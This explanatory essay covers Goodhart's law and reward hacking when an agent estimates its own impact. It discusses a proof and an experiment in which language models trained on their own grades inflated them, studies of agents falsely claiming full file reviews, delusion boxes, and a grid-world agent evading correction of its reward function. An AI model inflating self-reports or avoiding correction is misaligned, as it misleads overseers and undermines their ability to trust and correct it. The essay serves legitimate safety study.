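# Goodhart's law when an agent's estimate of its own impact is its reward

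## Background: rewards, proxies and estimates of impact

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone gains by raising it. It applies to exam scores, money-supply targets and the scores used to train AI systems. It also applies to estimates of impact, which are figures for how much difference someone's actions made. Charities, contractors and AI systems can all estimate their own impact, and whoever employs them may reward them based on those estimates. They then gain by raising their estimates, which can rise even when their actual impact doesn't.

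### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. Most of the exact vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical score. That score is the reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook lays out the loop in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At time step $t$ the agent receives a description of its situation, the state $S_t$, and picks an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a number, $R_{t+1}$, and finds itself in a new state. Its objective is the return, which in the simplest case is the plain sum of rewards up to a final step $T$:

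$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. One of the book's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. A simple policy for this robot is to search while the battery is high and recharge when it is low. In a language model, the policy is the whole trained network, which turns a prompt into text.

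Training makes an agent pursue reward by adjusting its policy after it acts, so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, used one of the simplest versions. The model writes an answer and receives a score. The algorithm subtracts a running average of recent scores from that score, then shifts the network's parameters towards answers that beat the average and away from answers that fell short. Each run repeated these steps 500 times.

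Planning uses prediction to choose actions, without changing the policy's parameters. The agent needs a model that mimics how its environment behaves (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). It runs candidate actions through the model and takes the one with the highest predicted total reward. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the basic operation as "arg max", which takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action that scores highest. Neither training nor planning requires the agent to understand what the reward is for, or to want it in any human sense, because training reinforces whatever raised the reward and planning selects whatever the model predicts will raise it.

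Sutton and Barto place the source of the reward outside the agent, and they draw the boundary at the limit of the agent's control. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment. So does whatever computes the reward, even if it sits inside the robot's casing, because the reward defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". An agent may know exactly how its reward works and still face a hard problem, just as a person can understand a Rubik's cube and fail to solve it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the clean boundary is an idealisation, since a real agent is made of the same sort of parts as the world around it and can act on those parts. If the agent produces its own reward, the source of the reward is inside the agent from the start.

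### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The intended reward is what designers want the agent to maximise. They can seldom measure it directly, so they use a proxy, a quantity they can measure. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Proxies for language models are less crude. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes their main sources: a reward model that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer, another AI system acting as judge, or a program such as a unit test that checks the result. Each reduces a goal with many aspects to a single number. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score, and if the fabrication is easier to produce, training will tend to favour it.

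Goodhart's law originated in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by monetary targets, and each chose the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he wrote that he had meant this as a humorous aside based on only limited observation. The popular wording comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's 2018 account adds that authorities also like to show that they have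 met their targets, and may hold back when they notice someone manipulating the outcome. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a more technical definition, in which optimisation collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four variants by how the collapse happens.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Almost no proxy meets this definition. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the reward function supplies the weights. With two different sets of weights, some change of behaviour nearly always raises one sum and lowers the other. Over the full range of policies, including those that choose at random, the only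 exceptions are a proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does and the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant. For any other proxy, the result guarantees that a harmful change exists among the possible policies, but it doesn't show whether a given training run will find it.

### Impact and the baseline

Impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the agent not acted. Write $Y$ for the actual outcome and $Y_0$ for the outcome without the agent, and impact is $I = Y - Y_0$. Someone can count $Y$. Nobody can count $Y_0$, because the world without the agent's action never occurred. An estimator (the agent itself, an auditor, another AI model) has to put a number in its place, and that number is the baseline, $B$. With $\hat Y$ for the outcome as reported, the impact estimate is

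$$\hat I = \hat Y - B$$

Inflation is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true value, and subtraction shows where it can come in:

$$\hat I - I = (\hat Y - Y) + (Y_0 - B)$$

The first bracket is an error about something that happened, and the second is an error about something that did not.

Suppose an agent sends vaccination reminders to the patients of a group of clinics. By the end of the season, 900 people have had the vaccine, and 800 of them would have had it without the reminders. The agent's impact is 100 additional vaccinations.

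The example assumes the baseline of 800. In a real season an estimator would have to derive it from a source such as last year's figure, a neighbouring district that sent no reminders, or a randomly chosen group of patients to whom the agent sent none. The random comparison is the best of these, but it still assumes that the two groups were alike and that nobody who got a reminder mentioned it to a friend who didn't. Every estimate of impact therefore rests on a model, whether the agent or an outside auditor makes it. Impact is also often a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in the baseline can cause a large error in the estimate. An honest estimator who puts the baseline at 760, five per cent too low, will report an impact of 140 instead of 100.

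Now suppose the report gives an impact of 300. There are at least three ways to get there.

- Count more vaccinations. The agent reports 1,100, perhaps by treating booked appointments as completed ones, and leaves the baseline at 800.
- Lower the baseline. The agent reports the correct 900 but puts the number who would have come anyway at 600, perhaps by taking as its comparison a year when the vaccine was scarce.
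- Claim credit for other people's work. Nurses at the clinics also telephoned patients, and their calls account for 200 of the 800. The agent adds those 200 to its own 100.

The estimate is inflated by 200 in all three cases, but some are easier to detect than others. Checking the clinics' records will expose the extra vaccinations. A critic of the baseline of 600 can only argue for a different model, because no record exists of a season without reminders. An agent that claims the nurses' work also subtracts 600 from 900, but here 600 is the correct figure for a different baseline, the number of people who would have had the vaccine with neither reminders nor telephone calls. If the nurses report their own 200 as well, the two reports add up to 500, although the two efforts together brought in only 300 people. An agent can inflate its estimate without saying anything false, for example by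 trying several defensible comparison years and keeping the most flattering one.

### Reward hacking and wireheading

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the designer meant the reward to encourage. Wireheading is reward hacking in which the agent interferes with how the reward reaches it, or with the measurement behind it. The word goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the rats kept pressing the button and even forgot to eat and sleep.

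Africa and Ting count wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, while other writers reserve "reward hacking" for exploits that leave the measurement alone. An experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) illustrates the difference, because both exploits were open to the same kind of agent. The agent moved around a small grid, where it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three artificial needs that grew over time: to see new views, to grasp an object and to open a door. Some agents learned to drop the key and pick it up again repeatedly, because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. This is reward hacking without wireheading, since the reward function registered each pick-up correctly but the designer had not wanted so many of them.

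To test wireheading, Metoyer gave agents an action that reset all three needs to zero, which gave them the full relief without a key or door. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it, from the same starting conditions.

Metoyer calculated that on every layout sampled, reaching the goal earned more than 0.75, the most that relief could total over a whole episode. The best available policy would therefore have pressed the reset once or twice and then finished the task. The agents' choices instead stayed close to random, unlike those of the compulsive rats of 1954. The easy reward from resetting had kept the training algorithm from learning the task at all. In one version of the experiment, a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to restore learning in every run.

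The two failures need different fixes. Jan Leike and colleagues argue in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that a designer can in principle stop an agent from exploiting a badly specified reward by specifying it better. A better specification does not help if the agent can bypass or alter whatever computes the reward. Africa and Ting argue that the system then needs an architecture that keeps the agent from controlling its reward signal.

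Ordinary reward hacking is well documented in language models, and training on rewards may make it more common. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant with additional reinforcement learning. The survey treats this single comparison within one model family as only suggestive.

### Self-made rewards

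Dario Amodei and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), worried that a sufficiently capable agent might tamper with its reward machinery and assign itself high reward "by fiat", for instance by interfering with the sensor that counts the score in a board game. If the reward is external, meaning that something other than the agent computes it (a test, a person, another model), the agent has to tamper with that system to assign itself high reward. A self-made reward comes from the agent's own account of what it achieved, so no tampering is needed.

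A designer can base such a reward on the agent's report, its later belief or its forecast. With a report, the reminder agent states a number at the end of the season and receives that number as its reward. With a later belief, the reward is the impact the agent believes, looking back, that it had. With a forecast, the agent predicts the impact of each plan before acting, and its reward is the prediction for the plan it chooses.

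## When the agent's report is the reward

If the reminder agent's reward is the impact it reports, it maximizes its reward by reporting the largest number it can. Africa and Ting formalized this situation as a decision problem, with a grade in place of the impact estimate. They proved that, under a few assumptions, inflating the grade is always the best policy, and then trained two language models to see whether the models would learn that policy.

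### The self-grading problem

At each step the agent receives a prompt $s$ and produces an answer $y$ together with a grade $g$, a number between 0 and 1 for how good the answer is. The intended reward, $R^*(s,y)$, is the true quality of the answer. The reward the agent actually receives is its own grade:

$$\tilde R = g$$

The answer does not appear in this formula, so it can affect the reward only through the way the agent grades it. An honest agent gives each answer roughly the grade it deserves, $g \approx R^*(s,y)$, and then better answers do earn more. Nothing in the set-up makes the agent honest, though. ("Lying" below means giving a grade above the honest one. It doesn't imply that a language model intends to deceive anyone.)

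Africa and Ting treat self-grading as the extreme case of a more general problem, a partially observable Markov decision process in which the agent gets observations of the world instead of the world's true state, and the reward depends only on those observations. A task-focused action changes the observations only by changing the world, while a wireheading action changes them directly. The robot that collects soda cans could raise its count by picking up a can, which is task-focused, or by tapping its can sensor, which is wireheading. A self-grading agent writes the observation itself, so it can wirehead simply by writing a 1.

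### The dominance lemma

Africa and Ting's lemma rests on these premises:

- Every reward lies between 0 and 1.
- In every state the agent can take an action, $a_w$, that earns an expected reward of 1. In the self-grading problem this action is any answer with a grade of 1.
- In every state, task-focused actions earn at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, and $r_{\text{task}}$ is less than 1.

So in every state, starting with $a_w$ is worth strictly more than starting with any task-focused action. This holds however heavily the agent weighs future rewards, which is set by a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. A reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ times its size.

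Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 earns 0.2 per step for honest work and 1 per step when it inflates its report. If it always inflates, it collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$. If it is always honest, it collects $0.2 \times 10 = 2$. If it is honest for the first step and inflates from then on, it collects $0.2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.2$.

The general proof follows the same steps. Inflating forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, and no policy can do better, because no single reward exceeds 1. An agent that starts with a task-focused action gets at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now. From the next step onwards the best it can do is to inflate forever, and that is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ after one step's discount. Subtracting gives

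$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

In the example the difference is $10 - 9.2 = 0.8$. This doesn't depend on the discount factor, so an agent loses the same amount by being honest for one step however patient it is. Patience matters only if the agent is always honest, in which case it loses 8 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 80 at 0.99.

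The proof hardly depends on the top reward being 1. If the best lie earned 0.6 in every state, honest work earned less, and nothing else earned more, the same steps would work with 0.6 in place of 1.

The upper bound matters more for impact than for grades. A grade can't exceed 1, but the reminder agent could report 300 extra vaccinations or three million. Without a cap, no false report is optimal, because a larger one always earns a higher reward.

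The cap on honest reward is the premise most likely to fail. An agent that gets every sum right can honestly give itself a 1 each time, so it gains nothing by lying. The gain from lying is $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, which is 0.8 for the agent in the example and 0.05 for one whose honest work earns 0.95.

### Inflated grades and the quality of the work

The lemma establishes that the agent will inflate its grades, but not that it will do bad work. Inflation removes the agent's reason to work well without giving it a reason to work badly. Suppose one answer has a true quality of 0.9 and another 0.1. Under honest grading, the better answer earns 0.8 more reward. If the agent grades every answer at 1, a policy of excellent answers earns the same reward as a policy of nonsense.

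Even a small penalty for time or computation breaks this tie. If the better answer carries a penalty of 0.05, the agent nets 0.95 from it and 1 from the nonsense. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, suggest that AI agents face a similar trade-off on difficult tasks, where finishing the work takes more effort but claiming to have finished still takes little. They asked twelve models to review collections of files and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, it misled the reader by claiming full coverage or not disclosing the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%.

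These figures show that false reports and poor work occur together in current agents, but they are weaker evidence for the cost explanation. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training had rewarded such reports, and agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) even found more false claims of success on easier tasks, where agents declared the task finished after very little exploration. On a set of tasks with everyday apps, false claims made up 75.8% of the failures among agents that explicitly signalled completion.

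### When lying is costly, hard to discover or unavailable

The lemma assumes that lying carries no penalty. Suppose instead that each lie reduces the agent's reward by $c$ on average, for instance because an auditor sometimes checks a report and imposes a penalty. Lying then yields a reward of $1 - c$, and honesty yields more once $c$ exceeds $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, so agents that do worse work need a larger expected penalty to deter them. If an agent's honest work yields 0.2, the expected penalty has to be more than 0.8, so an auditor who checks one report in ten has to impose a penalty of more than 8. If its honest work yields 0.9, an expected penalty just above 0.1 is enough.

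Inflated grades could also take a very long time to appear in training, even though inflation is the best policy by the lemma, because a training algorithm can only reinforce what the agent tries. In a simple model where the agent picks its grade from a fixed list, the average push towards a grade equals the probability of picking it multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average reward. An agent that gives itself a 1 half the time and an honest 0.2 otherwise has an average reward of 0.6, so the push towards 1 is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. If it gives itself a 1 only once in a thousand answers, the push is about 0.0008, some 250 times weaker.

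Language models don't start out in that position. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) derived this relation for a reward that penalises miscalibrated confidence. They also sampled ten answers per question from each of three models and had the models state their confidence. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and most of the wrong answers also came with high confidence. If self-grades follow the same pattern, a model would need little exploration to find inflated grades. It would have more trouble finding honest low grades, because it rarely tries them.

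The lemma does not cover states in which the agent cannot set its own grade. For example, training on majority votes rewards a model for agreeing with most of its own answers to a question, so the model cannot give itself the top score through any single answer. This restriction protects much less if the agent can undo it. In the example above, permanent honesty is worth 2. Regaining the ability to inflate after $n$ steps with no reward is worth $10 \times 0.9^n$, which stays above 2 for up to 15 steps, so the agent would give up 15 steps of honest reward to regain control of its grade.

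### Training two models on their own grades

Africa and Ting ran their experiment on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model had three tasks. In the sentiment task, it decided whether a film review was positive or negative. In the arithmetic task, it worked with single-digit numbers, and only an exact answer counted as correct. In the summarisation task, it wrote one sentence about a CNN/DailyMail news article. The external score for the summary was ROUGE, which measures how much of its wording a summary shares with a reference summary.

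Each run cycled through 100 examples over 500 rounds, so each example came up five times. The researchers kept the original network fixed and trained only a small set of added parameters. They called the three conditions Control, Honest and Selfgrade.

| Condition | What the model writes | What it receives as reward | Approximate result on summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | An answer | The external score | Reward and accuracy both 0.20 |
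| Honest | An answer, then a grade | The external score | Inflation 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | An answer, then a grade | Its own grade | Reward 0.95, accuracy 0.05, inflation 0.92 |

Inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy, where accuracy on summarisation means the ROUGE score. The figures are approximate, so they don't subtract exactly. Models in both the Honest and Selfgrade conditions graded themselves using the same prompt, and the conditions differed only in whether the grade set the reward. Any difference between them therefore comes from control over the reward.

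The reward in the Selfgrade condition rose quickly and levelled off near the maximum, as the lemma predicts. Accuracy stayed at about 0.05, a quarter of Control's. This fits the indifference described above, though the lemma doesn't predict a particular accuracy. Once the grades were high, nothing in the reward pushed the model to write better summaries. On sentiment, inflation was much smaller, at about 0.20.

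Saturation also stops most of the learning. When nearly every grade is a 1, the running average that the algorithm subtracts is also close to 1, so no answer scores much above it and the updates shrink towards zero. One of the researchers made a similar guess in the discussion under *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a post announcing the results. A commenter there asked whether a rise in Llama's arithmetic accuracy at the very end of training meant the model was beginning to recover. The researcher replied that the rise was within wide error bands and that longer runs would be needed to tell.

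On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still reached an accuracy of about 0.75, while Llama mostly abandoned the tasks in the Selfgrade condition. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and inflation as "additive reward sources". This is hard to reconcile with a reward that consists only of the grade, because a correct answer adds nothing to a grade that is already 1. A more likely explanation is that Mistral at first graded correct sums higher than incorrect ones, so training reinforced correct sums until the grades saturated. Mistral may also have been good at single-digit arithmetic from the start, with nothing in the reward to make it worse.

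### Why summarisation showed the most inflation

Africa and Ting hypothesise that honest work has a lower expected reward on ambiguous tasks, so the certain reward of a perfect grade becomes more attractive, and does so earlier in training. Their own Honest condition makes this doubtful. Inflation there was 0.55, so the average grade was at least 0.55, and it was about 0.75 if the Honest model summarised about as well as the Control model. A model that already gives its summaries 0.75 can gain only another 0.25 by lying.

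The ceiling on inflation explains more of the difference between the tasks. Since a grade cannot exceed 1, inflation cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy, and a model that always gives itself a 1 reaches that limit. At an accuracy of 0.05, inflation can be as high as 0.95. On sentiment, a model that got four reviews in five right and always gave itself a 1 would show inflation of only 0.20. The two tasks could therefore differ a great deal in inflation even if the models graded themselves identically on both.

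Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, proves the same limit for a model that judges its own answers right or wrong. The measured overstatement comes close to that limit where accuracy is low. After training on its own verdicts, a model that solved 21% of school maths problems overstated its success rate by 0.74, out of a possible 0.79. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, it solved 84% of a related set of problems and overstated its success rate by 0.09, out of a possible 0.16.

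Accuracy on summarisation was low partly because ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score poorly. The references are also poor. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) found that human annotators rated the CNN/DailyMail references below the output of most automatic systems. According to *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), such scores match human preferences considerably better when the references are better. A decent summary could therefore have a ROUGE score of 0.20. If the model gives that summary a 0.75 because it reads well, some of the 0.55 gap comes from comparing two different scales.

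A commenter on the researchers' post pointed out another way ambiguity may do harm. When quality is partly a matter of taste, a model that learns from its own grades will adapt to its own taste, which may differ from people's. The researcher who replied agreed. Checking the average grade for inflation would not reveal this problem, because the grades could accurately reflect the model's taste.

### The Honest condition

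In the Honest condition, the model still graded itself but gained nothing by inflating the grade, so the results give evidence on whether separating the grade from the reward works. Inflation was near zero or negative on arithmetic and sentiment, but about 0.55 on summarisation, which Africa and Ting attribute to overconfidence the models already had.

Giving the model control over its reward raised inflation on summarisation by 0.37, from 0.55 to 0.92. If the Honest model's accuracy was 0.20, the same as Control's, about 0.15 of that increase comes from lower accuracy in the Selfgrade condition and the rest, a little over 0.2, comes from higher grades.

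The good results on arithmetic and sentiment also need careful interpretation because they are averages. A model that gets 90% of its answers right and grades every answer 0.9 has no inflation, but its grades can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues note that a model can be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still fail to separate correct from incorrect answers.

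The way Africa and Ting trained the model in the Honest condition further complicates the comparison. Their updates combined the probabilities of the answer and the grade, although only the answer could affect the reward. If a summary scored above the running average, the update made both the summary and the grade that followed it more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of the simplest version of the method, in which every action in an episode receives the same signal, including actions that made no difference.

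In theory the effect on the grades cancels out. Suppose that after a certain answer the model gives a high grade with probability 0.8 and a low one with probability 0.2, and that the answer beat the running average by an amount $A$. If the model happens to give the high grade, the update raises that grade's score inside the network by $0.2A$. If it gives the low grade, the update lowers the high grade's score by $0.8A$. The average change is

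$$0.8 \times 0.2A - 0.2 \times 0.8A = 0$$

The same arithmetic makes it safe to subtract a running average. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that such a baseline does not bias the updates on average, because the policy is a probability distribution.

A single run can differ from the average because it samples only one answer in each of 500 rounds, so chance can push the grades up or down. Once the model gives a particular grade almost every time, it seldom samples the alternatives that could move it back. The same network produces the answer and the grade, so an update that improves the summaries may also change the grades. Africa and Ting also capped the size of each update, and a cap that trims rare large changes more than frequent small ones makes the cancellation inexact.

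Experiments with random rewards give some reason to take these effects seriously. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting results, in which random rewards seemed to improve reasoning in some models but not others. One explanation is a clipping rule in the training algorithm, which is different from Africa and Ting's cap. Other researchers attribute the gains to quirks of the algorithms and evaluations, and found that random rewards could make reasoning worse.

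Still, none of these effects seems more likely to raise grades than lower them, and language models often have high confidence before training. Existing overconfidence and the mismatch between grades and ROUGE are the simpler explanation for most of the 0.55. Comparing each model's grades before and after Honest training would show how much the training contributed.

### The limits of the experiment

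Africa and Ting tested two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three simple tasks, and they caution that larger models might behave differently. A stronger model might resist grade inflation, or it might exploit its control over the reward more subtly. The lie in this experiment was also simple, a single number that was too high. An agent that reports its own impact could mislead in other ways, such as choosing a baseline that makes its impact look larger. Africa and Ting call for tests of more complex tampering by agents that carry out longer tasks.

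Their remaining concern is that a model in the Honest condition might still have a reason to inflate its grades, even though they earn no reward. It could learn that people use the grades to decide whether to trust it, deploy it or train the next model on its output. An experiment that only disconnects the grade from the reward would not remove that reason.

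## When the agent's belief or forecast is the reward

The agents in the previous section could raise their reward by writing down a number they had no evidence for. A designer might hope to prevent this by rewarding the agent for what it believes about its impact, since stating a claim doesn't make the agent believe it. The reward could be either the agent's later belief or its forecast, but only rewarding later belief gives the agent a reason to deceive itself.

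### A button that changes a belief

Suppose that this season the reminder agent can either send its reminders, which it forecasts will save three lives, or press a button that alters its memory so that it will believe it saved 1,000 people. The button has no other effect, and the agent knows all this when it chooses.

Write $\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}$ for an average over possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities in the agent's present model, and $\hat I_{\text{later}}$ for the impact it will believe in afterwards. A later-belief agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

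$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}[\hat I_{\text{later}} \mid a]$$

and a forecast agent picks the action that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}[I \mid a]$$

| Action | Lives the agent expects to believe it saved | Lives it now forecasts it will save |
|---|---|---|
| Send the reminders | 3 | 3 |
| Press the button | 1,000 | 0 |

The later-belief agent presses the button and the forecast agent sends the reminders. Both use the same model and know that the button saves nobody, but the later-belief agent scores the button at 1,000 and the forecast agent scores it at 0. Both score the reminders at 3. The philosopher Robert Nozick posed a similar choice in 1974, with a machine that would give anyone who entered it the most pleasant delusions and make them useless to the real world.

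Honest work can't match the reward from pressing the button, just as it couldn't match a perfect self-grade in the dominance lemma. Pressing the button is harder to detect, though, because the agent then sincerely reports 1,000 lives saved. An auditor who compares its reports with its beliefs will find no discrepancy.

The forecast agent has no reason to make its model worse, but it can still go wrong because its model may contain errors and the highest of many forecasts is especially likely to be too high.

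### The delusion box

Research on this problem began with agents that can falsify what they observe. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. Each action has two parts, a command to the world and a short program for the box. The program can rewrite observations before they reach the agent. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

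Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box:

- A reinforcement-learning agent, which finds a reward between 0 and 1 in each observation and maximises the total.
- A goal-seeking agent, which scores once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and scores half as much for every step of delay.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
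- A knowledge-seeking agent, which wants observations that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box. For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since a box that exists can deliver a reward of 1 at every step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. Using it is therefore better once

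$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects a reward of 0.2 from honest work will use the box by the time it is 56% sure that the box exists. One that expects 0.9 needs to be 91% sure. Exploration can bring either agent close to certainty, so better honest work only delays the switch to the box.

The goal-seeking agent has a much lower threshold for using the box. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the right observations takes three, it will use the box at any probability of success above $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to output something easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent would learn nothing from the box, because it would see only what it had written itself. Ring and Orseau mostly argue for these results and give few full proofs, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers an idealised version that already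 knows how its environment works.

The reinforcement-learning agent only has to overwrite the reward. It can leave the rest of each observation intact and go on learning about the world, so it isn't deluded in the everyday sense. It may need to keep learning if the environment can also rewrite its code, because once its reward is secure, the remaining threat is that something will replace its program. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simple case, the best policy for such an agent is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to survive.

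Unlike the button, which changes what the agent believes, the delusion box changes what the agent sees. An agent that remembers programming the box has no reason to trust its output.

### Judging futures by the present function

Another early line of work dealt with agents that can change the reward function itself. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem, in his 2007 work on "Gödel machines", which can rewrite any part of their own code. Such a machine could replace its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. Schmidhuber's solution was to have the agent simulate possible futures and score them with the function it has now. With $S_t$ for the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ for the settings of the reward function at that time, an agent choosing at time $k$ maximises

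$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

A future in which the agent has given itself a more generous function then earns nothing extra, because the old function does the scoring.

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) came to a similar design from the objection that reinforcement learning agents maximise expected reward, which isn't what humans want from them. He proposed agents that apply a utility function directly to possible histories of actions and observations, and extended the design to agents that are uncertain which utility function is right.

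Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, explains the difference between a reinforcement learner and Dewey's agent with a box that calculates utility. A reinforcement learner predicts the box's output and tries to make it high, so it will modify the box if it can. Dewey's agent uses the box to evaluate futures. When it considers modifying the box, it evaluates that future with the unmodified box, so the modification gains it nothing. Demski compares this to the difference between using a word and talking about it. Dewey's design solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading.

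An agent that judges outcomes by its present reward function may avoid having that function corrected when it is wrong. Everitt and colleagues show this in a small grid world where the agent should push diamonds into a goal area but starts with a function that rewards rocks. A human user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the function itself by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects both. A "TI-considering" agent, where TI stands for time-inconsistency (a change in the agent's preferences over time), judges by its present function and foresees that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. A "TI-ignoring" agent also judges by its present function but plans as if it would always keep it. It has no incentive to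 avoid the user or touch the tiles, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

None of this protects against the delusion box. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would use the box too. The agent keeps its reward function intact, but the function takes observations as its input, so a future full of faked observations scores well. If the reminder agent's function counts the vaccinations shown on a clinic's display, faking the display earns as much reward as running a real campaign.

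### Rewards based on beliefs

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. He took the idea from his own motives. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and their happiness was what he cared about. When he watches a film, he sees and hears things that aren't happening, but he knows it's make-believe and doesn't revise his view of the real world.

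Hibbard's calculation has two steps. The agent takes its history $h$ of actions and observations and finds the program $q$ that best explains it, with a preference for shorter programs. That program is its model of the world. The agent then considers the hidden states $z$ that the world may have gone through, such as which patients really had the vaccine, and averages their utility:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h,z)$$

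The history the agent bases its belief on has to include its own actions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a patient was vaccinated, and the clinic's record reads "vaccinated" for 95% of those who were and 5% of those who weren't. Reading "vaccinated" raises the agent's belief to 95%. Now suppose the agent has just programmed a delusion box to display "vaccinated" whatever the record contains. Because the agent remembers doing this, it knows the reading is equally likely whether or not the patient was vaccinated, so its belief stays at 50% and it gains nothing from the box.

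The drawback is that the designer has to define the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The designer can only supply specifications, such as a person's name and photographs, that should match something in the model later. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. The method can't work if the designer knows nothing about the environment. Hibbard also supports his proposal with only two worked examples and doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

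The button is harder to resist than a delusion box because it alters the agent's model itself. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives a human example that is closer to the button. He doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that addiction would change his motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and the people close to him. This reasoning works only because he uses the model and motives he has before taking the drug. An agent with a belief-based reward resists the button for the same reason if it scores the future with beliefs formed by its present model.

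Everitt and colleagues analyse the incentives of such an agent by distinguishing its predictive model, which condenses its history into a belief state, from its reward function, which turns the belief state into a number. If the predictive model changes, the reward function can assign the wrong reward to the same beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for one notation would encourage the opposite behaviour under the other, even though the world had not changed.

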